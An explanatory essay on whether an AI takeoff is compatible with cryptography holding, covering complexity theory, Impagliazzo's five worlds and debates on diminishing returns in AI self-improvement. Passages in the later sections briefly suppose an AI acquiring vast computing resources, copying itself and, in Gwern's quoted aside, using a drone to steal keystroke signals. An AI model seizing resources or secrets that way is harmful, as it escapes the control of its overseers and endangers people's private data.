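# Fast AI progress and computationally intractable problems: can forecasts of a takeoff and confidence in cryptography both hold?

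## The two predictions and why they seem to conflict

Some forecasters expect artificial intelligence (AI) to go through a takeoff, a period in which its performance across tasks improves very fast, usually because AI does the research that improves AI. They say that by the end of the takeoff, AI will exceed people at almost every intellectual task. Other people, and sometimes the same people, expect well-made ciphers, the methods of scrambling data that protect bank payments and private messages, to hold against any AI that attacks them. Breaking ciphers has long been work for unusually clever people, so the two expectations seem hard to reconcile.

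### The takeoff prediction

Discussions of an AI takeoff usually start with I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, imagined a machine able to "far surpass all the intellectual activities" of even the cleverest person. He reasoned that because designing machines is one of those activities, the ultraintelligent machine could design a better one, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build such a machine within the twentieth century. Nobody did, but that is stronger evidence against his timeline than against his argument.

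The other founding text is *The Coming Technological Singularity* by Vernor Vinge (1993), a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction. Vinge predicted superhuman intelligence within thirty years and said he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He argued that progress would speed up once minds better than ours drove it, and that this progress would include creating even better minds "on a still-shorter time scale". He named the event the Singularity because he thought people's existing models of the future would stop working at that point.

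Both texts combine claims about speed (how fast AI improves), height (how good it eventually gets) and breadth (how many tasks the improvement reaches), but one of these claims can be true without the others. AI could improve very quickly for two years and then stall not far above the best people. It could also become superb at designing AI systems and stay mediocre at something else. Good's definition covers height ("far surpass") and breadth ("all"), and he inferred speed from them without giving a rate. Vinge puts speed first. His favourite comparison is with evolution. He argued that people solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does because they can try things out in their heads, and he expected the next step to be as large.

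A machine that surpassed people only at designing machines would be enough to start Good's feedback loop, even though the machine he defines has broader abilities.

Neither man's argument requires unlimited intelligence either. Good's yardstick is the cleverest human being, whose intelligence is finite. He also thought that even if electronic parts pulsed a million times faster than the brain's, the machine would probably have to be "ultraparallel", doing a great many things at once. Vinge distinguished "weak superhumanity", a mind like ours run at high speed, from "strong superhumanity", a mind of a better kind. He doubted that a dog's mind, sped up to do a thousand years of thinking, would produce a single human insight. At a speed-up of a million, the figure he used in one illustration, a century of thinking takes less than an hour, which is an enormous but finite advantage. Vinge's rhetoric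 is sometimes stronger than his argument (he wrote of "throwing away" all the previous rules), but the argument doesn't require a machine that can solve every problem it is given.

### Running time, P and NP

An algorithm is a fixed procedure that a computer can follow step by step. Computer scientists judge an algorithm by how the number of steps grows with the size of its input, which is usually measured by the number of bits (zeros and ones) needed to write the input down. The schoolbook method for multiplying two numbers of *n* digits takes roughly *n*² small multiplications, so doubling the number of digits roughly quadruples the work.

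An algorithm runs in polynomial time if the number of steps stays below some fixed power of the input size. In exponential time, each unit added to the input multiplies the number of steps. For example, an algorithm that tries every string of *n* bits has 2ⁿ strings to try, so each extra bit doubles its work.

| Input size *n* | *n*² steps | *n*³ steps | 2ⁿ steps | Time for 2ⁿ steps at a billion per second |
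|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 400 | 8,000 | about 1 million | a thousandth of a second |
| 40 | 1,600 | 64,000 | about 1.1 trillion | 18 minutes |
| 80 | 6,400 | 512,000 | about 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 38 million years |
| 128 | 16,384 | about 2.1 million | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ | about 10²² years |

Increasing *n* from 40 to 80 multiplies the *n*³ column by eight and the 2ⁿ column by about a trillion. A faster computer helps little with the exponential column, since a machine a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more bits in the same time.

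*P ?= NP* (Aaronson, 2017) defines P as the class of yes-or-no problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. NP is the class in which every "yes" has a reasonably short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. With a big jigsaw puzzle, for instance, there may be 10¹⁰⁰⁰ ways to arrange the pieces, but anyone can see at a glance whether a finished one fits. Every problem in P is also in NP. The P versus NP question is whether the reverse holds, so that every answer that is quick to check is also quick to find. Most computer scientists believe it doesn't, but nobody has proved this.

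### Keys and John Nash's letter

A cipher is an algorithm that scrambles a message using a key, a string of bits that authorized people keep secret. Without the key, the scrambled text should be useless.

In symmetric encryption, the sender and receiver share one secret key. The standard symmetric cipher, AES, uses keys of 128 bits or more. Strangers need a safe way to agree on a key before they can communicate securely. Public-key encryption avoids this problem by using a pair of related keys. The receiver publishes one, which anyone can use to encrypt a message, and keeps the other private to decrypt it. In RSA, a long-established public-key scheme, the published key contains the product of two very large prime numbers, and anyone who recovers the primes can work out the private key. Multiplying the primes is easy, but every known method for recovering them from the product on an ordinary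 computer takes more than polynomial time. A large enough quantum computer could do it quickly, so engineers are now moving to replacements.

The security writer and cryptographer Bruce Schneier writes in *The Intersection of Encryption and AI* (2026) that adding one bit to a key gives the defender slightly more work but doubles the attacker's. The doubling is exact only if the attacker can do no better than try keys one after another. Better methods exist against RSA, so its keys are commonly 2,048 bits long, while 128 bits can be enough for AES.

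The mathematician John Nash, later famous for game theory, had set out this way of thinking decades earlier in letters to the National Security Agency (NSA), the US codebreaking and eavesdropping service. The letters stayed in the agency's records centre until officials reviewed and declassified them in 2011, according to the National Cryptologic Foundation's *John Nash letters*. In *John Nash on cryptography*, Nash (1955) asked his readers to assume an enemy who knows everything about a cipher except the key. Nash observed that if the key has *r* bits, about *r* bits of scrambled message are enough, in principle, to determine it, provided the original message is not too predictable. That much message therefore contains the information needed to find the key, and the cipher's safety depends entirely on how long the enemy needs to compute it.

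Trying all 2ʳ possible values of an *r*-bit key is hopeless if the key is long enough. But there may be shortcuts, and Nash saw that a cipher's security depends on them. The newspaper puzzle in which each letter stands for another has about 4 × 10²⁶ possible keys, more than an 80-bit key allows, yet people solve it by hand because they can work out the key one letter at a time. Nash estimated that for such ciphers the work grows only as a small power of the key length, such as *r*² or *r*³. He conjectured that for almost all sufficiently complex ciphers, those in which the parts of the key interact in complicated ways, the average work grows exponentially. If so, people could design ciphers that were "effectively unbreakable", and the long contest between codemakers and codebreakers would end.

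He wrote that he could not prove the conjecture and did not expect anyone to. David S. Johnson pointed out in a 2012 history of the field that it is stronger than the statement that P and NP differ. An attacker can check a candidate key quickly, so finding the key is an NP search problem. Aaronson writes that if P equalled NP, and the algorithm for solving NP problems were fast in practice, essentially all the encryption on the internet could be broken. But a proof that P and NP differ would not by itself make any cipher safe, because there are different kinds of hardness.

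Nash also sent the NSA a cipher machine of his own design. By his formula, a version with twenty storage places (plus the one that takes in each new digit) has about 2.6 × 10⁴⁹ possible keys, far more than AES has with a 128-bit key. The agency called the principles "ingenious" in its reply but turned them down. In an internal note in its file on Nash, the agency wrote that the machine "affords only limited security". Researchers who studied the design after the letters became public found it easy to break.

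### What "AI will not break cryptography" can mean

Nash's conjecture could be true of most complex ciphers even though his own machine was weak. People who say that AI will not crack cryptography often fail to distinguish claims about ciphers in general from claims about a particular system. A third kind of claim concerns secrets that leak without any codebreaking.

The most ambitious version of the prediction about cryptography is that AI will not defeat the mathematics. A cipher rests on a hardness assumption, an unproved but well-tested statement that some problem has no efficient solution, and the prediction is that AI will not find one. A consultancy-style article, *Why AI Cannot Break Modern Encryption*, claims that however advanced machine learning becomes, it "cannot overcome the hardness assumptions that secure cryptographic systems". Keith Adams, a technologist who was at Facebook's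 AI laboratory from its early days, reaches a similar conclusion with a better argument. In *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, Adams (2026) complains that nobody can prove theorems about "intelligence", whereas complexity theory classifies a problem by all possible ways of solving it, including ways nobody has thought of, so a truly hard problem is hard for any solver, however smart.

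That much is right, but it does not establish which problems are truly hard, so the article's "cannot" goes too far. If a hardness assumption is false, an efficient method exists, and a very capable AI could plausibly find it. Adams concedes this risk but thinks it is minute. Others think it is large enough to worry about, as the title of AI Frontiers' *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* shows.

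One scheme can fail while others stand, because its designers made a mistake or because it rests on a problem that was easier than they believed. In a comment that Willison (2026) reproduced in July, the cryptographer Matthew Green was relaxed about this. Standards bodies were still weighing candidate replacements for the older public-key schemes, so he thought there could hardly be a better time for AI to get good at attacking them, unless it undermined "all of our hard problems altogether". Someone with that view can expect AI to break several schemes and still expect cryptography to survive.

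Attackers can also steal secrets without breaking the encryption. Schneier has argued since 2000 that mathematics can secure things only through software, hardware and users, each of which brings its own weaknesses. By June 2026 he was saying that AI had a superhuman ability to find software flaws and write programs that exploit them. *Complexity no Bar to AI*, by the essayist Gwern, lists ways the NSA has obtained secrets with the mathematics intact: it has intercepted computers in the post to plant bugs, tapped the private cables between data centres, and stolen keys. Secrets can also leak without an attack. In 2025 senior US officials used the messaging app Signal to discuss a military strike and added a journalist to the group by mistake. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow noted in *Why Can't We Break Cryptography?* (2025), on the blog Computational Complexity, that people worried about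 the phones and the human error, but almost nobody worried about the encryption.

Hardly anyone who has thought about it claims that AI will be unable to steal secrets, but even some people who expect a great deal of AI support the narrower claim that some mathematical problems in cryptography will remain too hard for it. In a 2016 online debate, a complexity theorist posting as lazygraduatestudent argued that people could keep messages from a superintelligence by using two simple devices, joined by a wire, that only edited text and ran RSA. Gwern, arguing the other side, scoffed at the idea that anyone would build and guard such devices properly, and suggested that an AI might send a drone to pick up stray signals from the keyboard. But he granted that it could not find an AES key by trying every possible key.

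### The conflict in three sentences

With theft set aside, the apparent contradiction is short enough to write out:

1. AI will soon do every intellectual task better than people.
2. Breaking ciphers is an intellectual task.
3. AI will not break ciphers.

I. J. Good, who worked as a codebreaker at Bletchley Park, would have agreed that breaking ciphers is an intellectual task. It seems to follow that one of the other two sentences is false.

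An AI could be better than people at breaking encryption and still fail to break it, because being better at a task implies succeeding only if people already succeed or come close. lazygraduatestudent illustrates this with the board game Go. Working out exactly who wins from a randomly chosen position, and by how much, is probably beyond any computer that anyone could ever build. An AI can easily beat every human player without doing this, since humans can't do it either. Aaronson says much the same about the larger fear of machines taking over. They would need only better rules of thumb than evolution gave us, not the ability to solve arbitrary NP problems quickly.

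An AI can likewise get much better at attacking a cipher without breaking it. If it tried keys a million times faster than the machine in the table, searching all the 128-bit keys would take about 10¹⁶ years instead of 10²², which is still several hundred thousand times the age of the universe.

This shows that the three sentences can all be true together, not that they are. Good codebreakers usually succeed as the newspaper solver does, by noticing that they can work out the key one part at a time, rather than by trying keys faster. If a modern cipher has a weakness of that kind, a more capable AI is more likely to find it, and "better than people" could quickly become "successful"; if it has none, there is nothing for the AI to find. The prediction that AI will not break ciphers therefore depends mostly on whether the ciphers have such weaknesses.

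Both arguments therefore need a premise that the three sentences do not contain. The argument that a coming takeoff dooms encryption assumes that usable shortcuts exist for breaking it. The opposite argument, that a takeoff must fail because some problems defeat every solver, assumes that improving AI is one of those problems, and the strength of AES is no evidence for that.

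## What it means for a problem to be intractable

Computer scientists call a problem intractable if it could be solved in principle, but only with more time, memory or energy than anyone could ever have. In arguments about AI, people often use "intractable" or "hard" more loosely. They may mean that no general method can solve the problem, that every method has been proved slow, or that mathematicians suspect every method is slow because nobody has found a fast one. A more capable solver would do much better on some of these problems and no better on others.

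### Problems with no general method

In 1900 David Hilbert challenged mathematicians to design a "purely mechanical procedure" for deciding whether any mathematical statement is true. In the 1930s Kurt Gödel, Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed that no such procedure exists. Turing's example was the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will stop or run forever on a given input. This problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm gives the right answer for every program and input.

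To prove this, suppose a program H always correctly determines whether a given program stops on a given input. We can then write a second program, D, which takes the text of any program and uses H to find out whether that program stops when given its own text as input. D does the opposite, looping forever if H outputs "stops" and stopping if H outputs "runs forever". When D runs on its own text, it does the opposite of what H outputs about it, so H is wrong and cannot exist as supposed. Fortnow's *The Status of the P versus NP Problem* traces this style of argument, called diagonalization, to Georg Cantor's work on infinite sets in 1874.

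The proof does not depend on how H works, so it applies to an advanced AI as much as to a ten-line script. But it only rules out a method that works for every program. For example, a program can search for a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem and stop if it finds one. Andrew Wiles's proof of the theorem in the 1990s showed that this program never stops. A more capable solver could settle more cases like this one.

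### Problems that provably take exponential time

Chess is different because a player with unlimited time could work through every line of play. But in 1981 Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved that no fast method can decide, for every position on an *n* × *n* board, whether White can force a win. Their version of chess omits the rule that declares a draw after fifty moves without a capture or pawn move. They showed how to translate any exponential-time computation into a position on a big enough board, so that White can force a win exactly when the computation's answer is "yes". A fast method for the chess problem would therefore give a fast method for all those computations, and diagonalization had already shown that some of them have none.

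Fraenkel (1996), in *Combinatorial Games*, called this "a provable intractability" and explained why games tend to be harder than puzzles. Someone planning a tour of many cities asks whether any route costs less than a certain amount, and a single such route is enough to show that the answer is yes. A chess player asks whether White has a move such that, whatever Black replies, White has another move such that, whatever Black replies, and so on until the game ends. Showing that White does takes a plan that covers every reply. Fraenkel likened the difference to the one between an autopsy and surgery.

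A more capable AI cannot get round the theorem, but the theorem concerns only perfect play on boards of every size. A machine can beat every human player without achieving this, as in Go.

### NP-complete problems

Suppose a teacher wants to put 40 students into compatible pairs. There are more than three hundred billion trillion ways to pair them up, but the teacher needn't try them all, because Jack Edmonds published an efficient (polynomial-time) algorithm for this in 1965. Nobody knows an efficient method for dividing students into compatible groups of three, or for seating them all at a round table with no incompatible neighbours. Fortnow uses these last two problems to introduce NP-complete problems, the hardest problems in NP. An efficient algorithm for any NP-complete problem would give an efficient algorithm for every problem in NP.

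Fraenkel called NP-complete problems "conditionally intractable". The best known methods take exponential time in the worst case, but a polynomial-time method for any one of them, such as seating plans, would yield polynomial-time methods for all the others. Researchers have identified thousands of NP-complete problems in fields from biology to physics, and decades of failure to find a polynomial-time method for any of them are the main reason to think that P and NP differ.

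As of late November 2026 nobody had proved it. *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet* (Maier, 2026) described a public attempt by the design-tool company Brilliant, which used many AI agents to work on the question and a proof-checking program to check every claim. After about twenty hours the agents had 457 checked lemmas (intermediate results), but Maier didn't think these brought an answer any closer.

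If P = NP, a sufficiently capable AI might find a polynomial-time algorithm for NP-complete problems that everyone else has missed. If P ≠ NP, no such algorithm exists, but an AI could still do very well on the cases that people care about, because NP-completeness concerns the worst inputs, and these may be rare.

### Hard on typical inputs

A cipher needs a problem that is hard on average, which means hard on typical inputs drawn from some stated distribution. A problem that is hard only on rare inputs is not enough, because a bank that generates a new key needs near certainty that this particular key will be hard to find.

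How hard a problem typically is depends heavily on the distribution of its instances. Finding a factor of a large number picked at random is trivial half the time, because the number is even. If someone instead multiplies two large random primes, as RSA users do, factoring the product is typically about as hard as factoring gets, as far as anyone knows.

Leonid Levin developed the first general theory of average-case hardness in the 1980s, and Impagliazzo (1995), in *A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity*, restated Levin's definition in a simpler form. A problem is easy on average if some algorithm can meet any failure rate δ the user chooses, such as one in a thousand. The algorithm must either answer correctly or output "don't know", and it may output "don't know" on at most a fraction δ of inputs. Its running time must be polynomial in both the input size and 1/δ, so reducing the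 failures to one in a million may take longer, but only polynomially longer. Impagliazzo pointed out that someone who samples inputs at random to stump the algorithm will need a long time to find one that takes it a very long time to solve. The person posing the problems therefore has at most a polynomial advantage over the solver.

A cipher's designer wants a much bigger advantage than that. If the problem is hard on average, a more capable attacker can't succeed by waiting for an easy case, because easy cases are very rare.

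### Hard at a particular size

P, NP and exponential time describe how running time grows as inputs get longer without limit, so they imply nothing about any single input. Aaronson (2019) explained this in the comments on the blog post *NP-complete Problems and Physics* to a reader who wondered whether the P versus NP question is itself in P or in NP. It is in neither, because those classes contain infinite families of questions and this is one question. For any one yes-or-no question, either a program that prints "yes" or a program that prints "no" gives the right answer instantly, and the only difficulty is knowing which.

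The same trick works for any finite set of inputs, with a table of answers in place of a single word. *Computational Complexity of Games and Puzzles*, an online catalogue, therefore lists ordinary 8 × 8 chess as a finite game and gives the exponential-time result only for *n* × *n* boards. Ordinary chess formally takes constant time, since a player could look up each position in a table, but there are more than 10⁴⁰ positions, so nobody will ever build the table. Searching every key of 128-bit AES also formally takes constant time, because the number of keys is fixed, but this doesn't make the search practical.

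Polynomial growth doesn't guarantee speed either. Aaronson contrasts a polynomial algorithm that takes *n*¹⁰⁰⁰ steps with an exponential one that takes 1.0000001ⁿ. On an input of only two bits, the polynomial algorithm takes 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps, or about 10³⁰¹, and would never finish. A machine doing a billion steps a second could run the exponential algorithm on an input of 270 million bits in about nine minutes. The polynomial algorithm becomes faster only at around 260 billion bits, where neither would be practical to run.

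Aaronson adds that such algorithms are rare. Most of the problems in P that people care about can be solved in roughly *n*, *n*² or *n*³ steps, and when the first polynomial method for a problem takes *n*⁶ or *n*¹⁰ steps, later work often lowers the exponent. The theory is a decent guide to practice, but users of a cipher need an estimate of how hard it is to break at the key size they use.

That estimate is the cipher's concrete hardness. In the textbook *Cryptography*, Stinson (1995) suggests calling a cipher computationally secure if the best algorithm for breaking it needs at least *N* operations, for some stated number *N*. In practice, cryptographers can only count the operations that the best *known* algorithm needs. A capable AI could lower that count by finding a better algorithm. It couldn't go below the true minimum, but nobody knows that minimum for the ciphers in everyday use.

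### The one-time pad

Nash's point that a long enough scrambled message determines the key doesn't apply to every cipher. In 1917 the engineer Gilbert Vernam described an exception, the one-time pad. Its users choose a completely random key of the same length as the message and use it only once. People thought the pad was unbreakable for over thirty years before anyone proved it, according to Stinson's *Cryptography*. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, published the proof in 1949.

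Each letter stands for a number, from A = 0 to Z = 25. The sender adds each letter of the key to the matching letter of the message, going back to A after Z. For example, if the message is GO and the random key is RD, G (6) plus R (17) makes 23, which is X, and O (14) plus D (3) makes 17, which is R, so the sender transmits XR.

An eavesdropper with unlimited computing power can try all 26 × 26 = 676 keys. RD turns XR back into GO, but KD turns it into NO, DC into UP, and QJ into HI. Each of the 676 possible two-letter messages appears under exactly one key. Since all keys are equally likely, the sender had a 1/676 chance of transmitting XR whatever the message was.

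Now suppose the eavesdropper believed beforehand that the message was GO with probability 0.7 and NO with probability 0.3. By Bayes's rule, the probability of GO after seeing XR is

(0.7 × 1/676) ÷ (0.7 × 1/676 + 0.3 × 1/676) = 0.7,

exactly what it was before. Shannon called this perfect secrecy. The search produces a list of every possible message, and no amount of intelligence can pick out the right one, because XR carries no information about which it is.

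Perfect secrecy requires long keys. If the sender draws only one random letter, R, and uses it for both positions, GO becomes XF. There are only 26 possible keys, so the eavesdropper can rule out 650 of the 676 messages, including NO. Shannon proved that perfect secrecy needs at least as many possible keys as possible messages. The users must therefore share an enormous amount of key in advance, which is why hardly anyone uses the pad. A thief who copies the key can also read every message encrypted with it.

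### Impagliazzo's five worlds

Practical ciphers have short keys, so their security depends on the unproved assumption that certain problems are hard to solve. Russell Impagliazzo, a complexity theorist at the University of California, San Diego, sorted the possibilities for which kinds of problems are hard into five worlds, any of which might be ours. The worlds differ partly in whether one-way functions exist. These are functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse on typical inputs. Multiplying two large primes may be an example.

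| World | NP problems | Ciphers with a shared secret key | Public-key encryption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | Easy, even in the worst case | No | No |
| Heuristica | Hard in the worst case, easy on average | No | No |
| Pessiland | Hard on average, but no one-way functions | No | No |
| Minicrypt | Hard on average, with one-way functions | Yes | No |
| Cryptomania | Hard on average, with one-way functions | Yes | Yes |

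(The "no" entries concern ciphers that rely on hardness. The one-time pad works in all five worlds.)

The young Carl Friedrich Gauss is supposed to have annoyed his teacher by instantly adding up the numbers from 1 to 100. In Impagliazzo's version of the story, the teacher, named Grouse, wants revenge. He tries to set a problem that Gauss can't solve but whose answer Grouse can then show to the class.

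In Algorithmica, P = NP or something close to it holds, such as NP problems having fast algorithms that make random choices. Grouse can't stump Gauss, because Gauss can turn any method of checking an answer into a method of finding one. Impagliazzo expected computers in this world to learn any human task from an expert's examples, and to find a proof of any theorem in about the time it takes to write the proof down. But there would be no secrets, because one-way functions can't exist there. *Impagliazzo's Five Worlds*, lecture notes by Kabanets and Andrews (2011), explains that reversing an easily computed function, like finding a key, is an NP search problem, and those are easy in Algorithmica. People would have to identify one another by physical measurements, over channels that nobody could tamper with.

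In Heuristica, hard problems exist but are themselves hard to find. Grouse might need a week to come up with a problem that takes Gauss more than a day, and a year for one that takes him more than a month. Impagliazzo noticed that Heuristica can still be worse than Algorithmica, because the time needed to solve a problem can depend on how long it took to think up. If a solution takes twice as long as the problem did, and each solution suggests the next problem, the total time triples at every step. After twenty steps it is about 3.5 billion times the original. Cryptography fails in Heuristica because legitimate users would have to work nearly as hard as the people spying on them.

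Impagliazzo considered Pessiland the worst of all possible worlds. Grouse can easily produce problems that Gauss can't solve, but Grouse can't solve them either. Suppose Grouse had a procedure that turned random choices into a hard problem together with its solution. Because Pessiland has no one-way functions, Gauss could work backwards from the problem to the random choices, rerun the procedure and read off the solution. Ciphers need problems that friends can solve and eavesdroppers can't, so Pessiland has no ciphers.

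In Minicrypt, one-way functions exist, so Grouse can finally beat Gauss by picking an input, computing the output and asking Gauss for an input that produces it. People who already share a small secret can talk privately, and anyone can sign messages electronically, but two strangers on an open line can't agree on a secret.

In Cryptomania, Grouse and his favourite pupil can talk in front of the class and agree on a problem that they can both solve but Gauss, who hears every word, cannot. Impagliazzo thought this world was the closest to reality but called the existence of public-key cryptography "fragile at best". In 1995, every trusted public-key scheme relied on the difficulty of factoring or a few closely related problems. Cryptographers have since built schemes on other problems, especially ones involving lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

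Theorists are still trying to rule out some of these worlds. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) maps possibilities between Heuristica and Pessiland. *Quantum Pessiland* (2026) examines whether a world where NP is hard on average could lack even quantum cryptography, which may not need one-way functions.

For simplicity, Impagliazzo assumed that if an algorithm exists, the inhabitants of the world know it. In reality, we might live in Algorithmica without knowing it. A very capable AI couldn't change which world we live in, because the worlds differ in which algorithms exist. But it could find an algorithm that shows which world we live in, and ciphers that had seemed safe only because nobody knew that algorithm would then fail.

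### Why P ≠ NP would not make ciphers safe

A proof of P ≠ NP would not settle whether encryption is safe, because P ≠ NP holds in both Heuristica and Pessiland, and neither has practical ciphers. We would also need to prove that some NP problems are hard on average, and that people can generate hard cases along with their solutions. *Average-Case Complexity* (Bogdanov and Trevisan, 2006, revised 2021), a survey, describes it as a long-standing open question whether one-way functions can be based on P ≠ NP alone. Public-key encryption needs more than one-way functions, since Minicrypt has them but has no public-key encryption. Even a proof that we live in Cryptomania might cover only growth rates, in which case it would guarantee nothing about RSA with 2,048-bit keys.

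Solving P versus NP would threaten cryptography only if the answer were a proof that P = NP with an algorithm fast enough to use. A proof that P ≠ NP would not threaten it, and neither would a proof that P = NP whose algorithm took *n*¹⁰⁰⁰ steps. News coverage tends to skip these distinctions. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026), an Axios story, appeared under a summary warning that if AI solves P versus NP, everything from bank transactions to nuclear secrets is at risk.

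*rethinking hueristica* (2024), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, explains why Heuristica can't describe the present day, when computers solve many NP problems well and encryption still holds. Encryption needs problems that are hard on average, and Heuristica has none. Solving many of the problems that come up in practice is a weaker achievement than solving NP problems on average, and the five worlds don't distinguish between the two. Fortnow uses the name Optiland for a world where computers solve many NP problems well and encryption still holds.

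### Brains and quantum computers

Turing's theorem applies to every computer, and also to brains if a computer could in principle simulate them. Some people, most famously the physicist Roger Penrose, deny that a computer could. Shannon's theorem applies to brains without that assumption, because no reader can recover information that a message doesn't contain. The chess theorem applies to every computer that follows fixed rules step by step, but the 1981 proof doesn't by itself rule out a shortcut that uses randomness or quantum effects.

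The other limits are conjectures. Nobody has proved that NP-complete problems need more than polynomial time, that any NP problem is hard on average, or that breaking AES takes anything like 2¹²⁸ steps. Aaronson writes that if P ≠ NP, the limit on NP-complete problems would hold for all ordinary digital computers and plausibly for human brains. It would therefore be no reason to expect AI to stay below human level.

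In 1994 Peter Shor found polynomial-time quantum algorithms for factoring and discrete logarithms, the problems underlying the older public-key schemes. Both problems have a hidden repeating pattern that a quantum computer can detect, but most problems don't seem to have one. Aaronson, who posted *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) on his blog, warns in the blog's banner that quantum computers won't solve hard problems instantly "by just trying all solutions in parallel". A quantum computer can hold a combination of all the candidate answers, but measuring it yields only one of them, at random, unless the algorithm has made the wrong ones cancel out. For searches with no structure, the best possible quantum method reduces *N* tries to roughly the square root of *N*, which turns 2ⁿ into 2ⁿᐟ², still an exponential number.

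Nobody knows how to solve NP-complete problems in polynomial time on a quantum computer, and Fortnow thinks it is "not likely" to be possible. Undecidable problems remain undecidable on a quantum computer, because an ordinary computer can simulate a quantum one, though slowly. Grabowska and Gunia (2024), in *On quantum computing for artificial superintelligence*, examined whether quantum hardware might set off an intelligence explosion. They found large speed-ups for particular computations, but no way to compute anything a Turing machine cannot and no evidence that general intelligence depends on quantum effects, so they doubt that quantum computing alone would produce a superintelligence.

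## Whether rising difficulty would stop a takeoff

The difficulty of improving AI might rise faster than any solver's ability. Each improvement would then take more effort than the last, and I. J. Good's feedback loop would slow to a stop on its own. The novelist Ramez Naam used complexity theory to argue that this would happen, and Microsoft's former chief technology officer Nathan Myhrvold used similar reasoning to argue that people would always have work that machines couldn't take over.

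### Naam's and Myhrvold's arguments

Naam made his case in two guest posts for the science fiction writer Charlie Stross. The first was *The Singularity Is Further Than It Appears*. The second, *Why AIs Won't Ascend in the Blink of an Eye*, added some mathematics. Hertling (2014), in *The singularity is still closer than it appears*, praised both posts but disagreed with them. He compared the question to the Drake equation, which estimates the number of alien civilizations by multiplying several quantities that nobody knows well.

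Naam's main example was computational chemistry. A dollar buys trillions of times more computing power than it did in the 1950s, but simulating molecules is still hard because the number of steps grows much faster than the size of the system. Even the fastest and crudest methods take about N² steps for a system of size N. Naam suspected that the difficulty of designing minds grows in a similar way. If it is an N² problem, he wrote, an AI twice as intelligent as the entire team that built it could design a new AI only 70% as intelligent as itself.

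His figure follows if designing a mind of level N takes N² units of work and a designer of level L can do L units in the time available. The best mind it can design has level √L. A designer of level 2 can therefore design a mind of level √2, or about 1.41, which is 71% of its own level. That mind could design one of level 1.19, which could in turn design one of level 1.09.

But the example doesn't quite add up. The team has level 1 and has just built a mind of level 2, which costs 4 units of work. If the team could do 4 units, a designer twice as able could do 8 in the same time, and √8 is about 2.83. The AI's first design would be 41% better than itself, not 29% worse. Naam's second post does start from a level-1 designer that can create a level-2 mind, with "level" meaning ability to do AI research. On the simplest reading of that rule, successive generations go like this:

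| Work needed to design level N | Levels of successive generations | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional to N | 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, … | None |
| Proportional to N² | 1, 2, 2.83, 3.36, 3.67, … | 4 |
| Exponential (eᴺ) | 1, 2, 2.69, 2.99, 3.10, … | About 3.15 |

Naam concluded from a reader's spreadsheet of such cases that almost any faster-than-proportional rise in difficulty would prevent a runaway. That holds in the table, but the process still reaches three or four times the ability of the whole original team before it stops, and it stops only because every designer gets the same time and hardware and starts from scratch.

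Myhrvold argued more loosely that because theorists have proved that some mathematical problems will always be difficult or impossible for computers, people who can make progress on such problems need never fear running out of work. He thought intelligence, too, was a huge collection of tasks of very different complexity, and that plenty of them would remain for people. Gwern replied that Myhrvold's own examples of AI's successes, chess and Go, are hard in the same way that is supposed to protect mathematicians. The reasoning also has a gap, because a problem that is hard for every possible computer isn't any easier for a person. An endless supply of hard problems therefore doesn't show who will be better at making progress on them.

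### Gwern's reconstruction

In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, Gwern filled in the missing steps to turn this kind of reasoning into a complete argument:

1. Most tasks that an intelligent agent faces belong to difficult complexity classes.
2. Agents can solve such tasks only when they are small.
3. The best agent will therefore solve only slightly larger cases than its rivals.
4. Solving a slightly larger case brings only a slightly greater reward.
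5. Slightly greater rewards make little difference in the long run.
6. An AI that becomes the best agent will therefore have only small long-term effects.
7. If each AI has small effects, all AIs together have small effects.
8. AI will therefore have only small long-term effects.

Gwern accepted that the conclusion follows from the premises but rejected the premises. On step 1, he argued that agents can usually settle for approximate answers or methods that work on typical cases. His other objections concern resources, the value of small advantages, and what happens when an advantage repeats.

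Naam's calculation uses the same amount of computing for every generation. Gwern pointed out that an able agent can acquire more, as people have done by taking over much of the biosphere's energy and building supercomputers. Suppose the AI obtains 10,000 times as much computing. If the work of designing a mind of level N grows as N², the AI can design a mind of 100 times the level. If the work grows as eᴺ, the same increase adds only about nine levels. Extra resources therefore do much more to sustain a takeoff when difficulty grows moderately than when it grows exponentially. Acquiring them also takes time, because somebody has to build the chips and power stations.

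Gwern also noticed that an AI can always copy itself at almost no cost, and the copy is exactly as intelligent as the original, so Naam's picture of AIs designing less and less intelligent successors can't be literally right. Copying also matters for step 7. A human Go champion takes fifteen years or more to train, and the next champion has to start from nothing, while anyone with suitable hardware can run another copy of a Go program. A million copies of one moderately useful AI researcher could have a large effect even if each had a small one.

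Naam had objected that his AI would not reach "escape velocity". Gwern answered that Good's and Vinge's arguments require only that improvement end somewhere above human level, not that it accelerate forever. He thought diminishing returns were normal in nature. A mouse has 284 times as many neurons as a fly but is hardly 284 times as clever, and a human has 113 times as many as a cat. Each extra neuron probably brought less than the one before, yet humans still reached the moon. The comparison is suggestive at best, because neuron counts measure intelligence poorly. Elephants have about three times as many neurons as people but have achieved nothing comparable, which Gwern attributed to their enormous bodies.

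His examples from competition are better. A horse can win a race by a fraction of a second, and a shipping company whose profits are a few per cent of revenue would gain a major advantage by planning routes 1 or 2% better. Small advantages can also add up. Magnus Carlsen's peak chess rating was about 2882, and in 2016 the program Komodo was rated 3358. The standard rating formula gives Komodo an expected score of

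1 ÷ (1 + 10^((2882 − 3358)/400)) ≈ 0.94

against Carlsen in a single game. If we ignore draws and treat this as a 94% chance of winning, Komodo would win 99.8% of five-game matches. Carlsen would take one game in 17 but only one match in 500. Steps 4 and 5 fail in any setting like this, where a small edge decides who gets the prize or where the same contest happens again and again.

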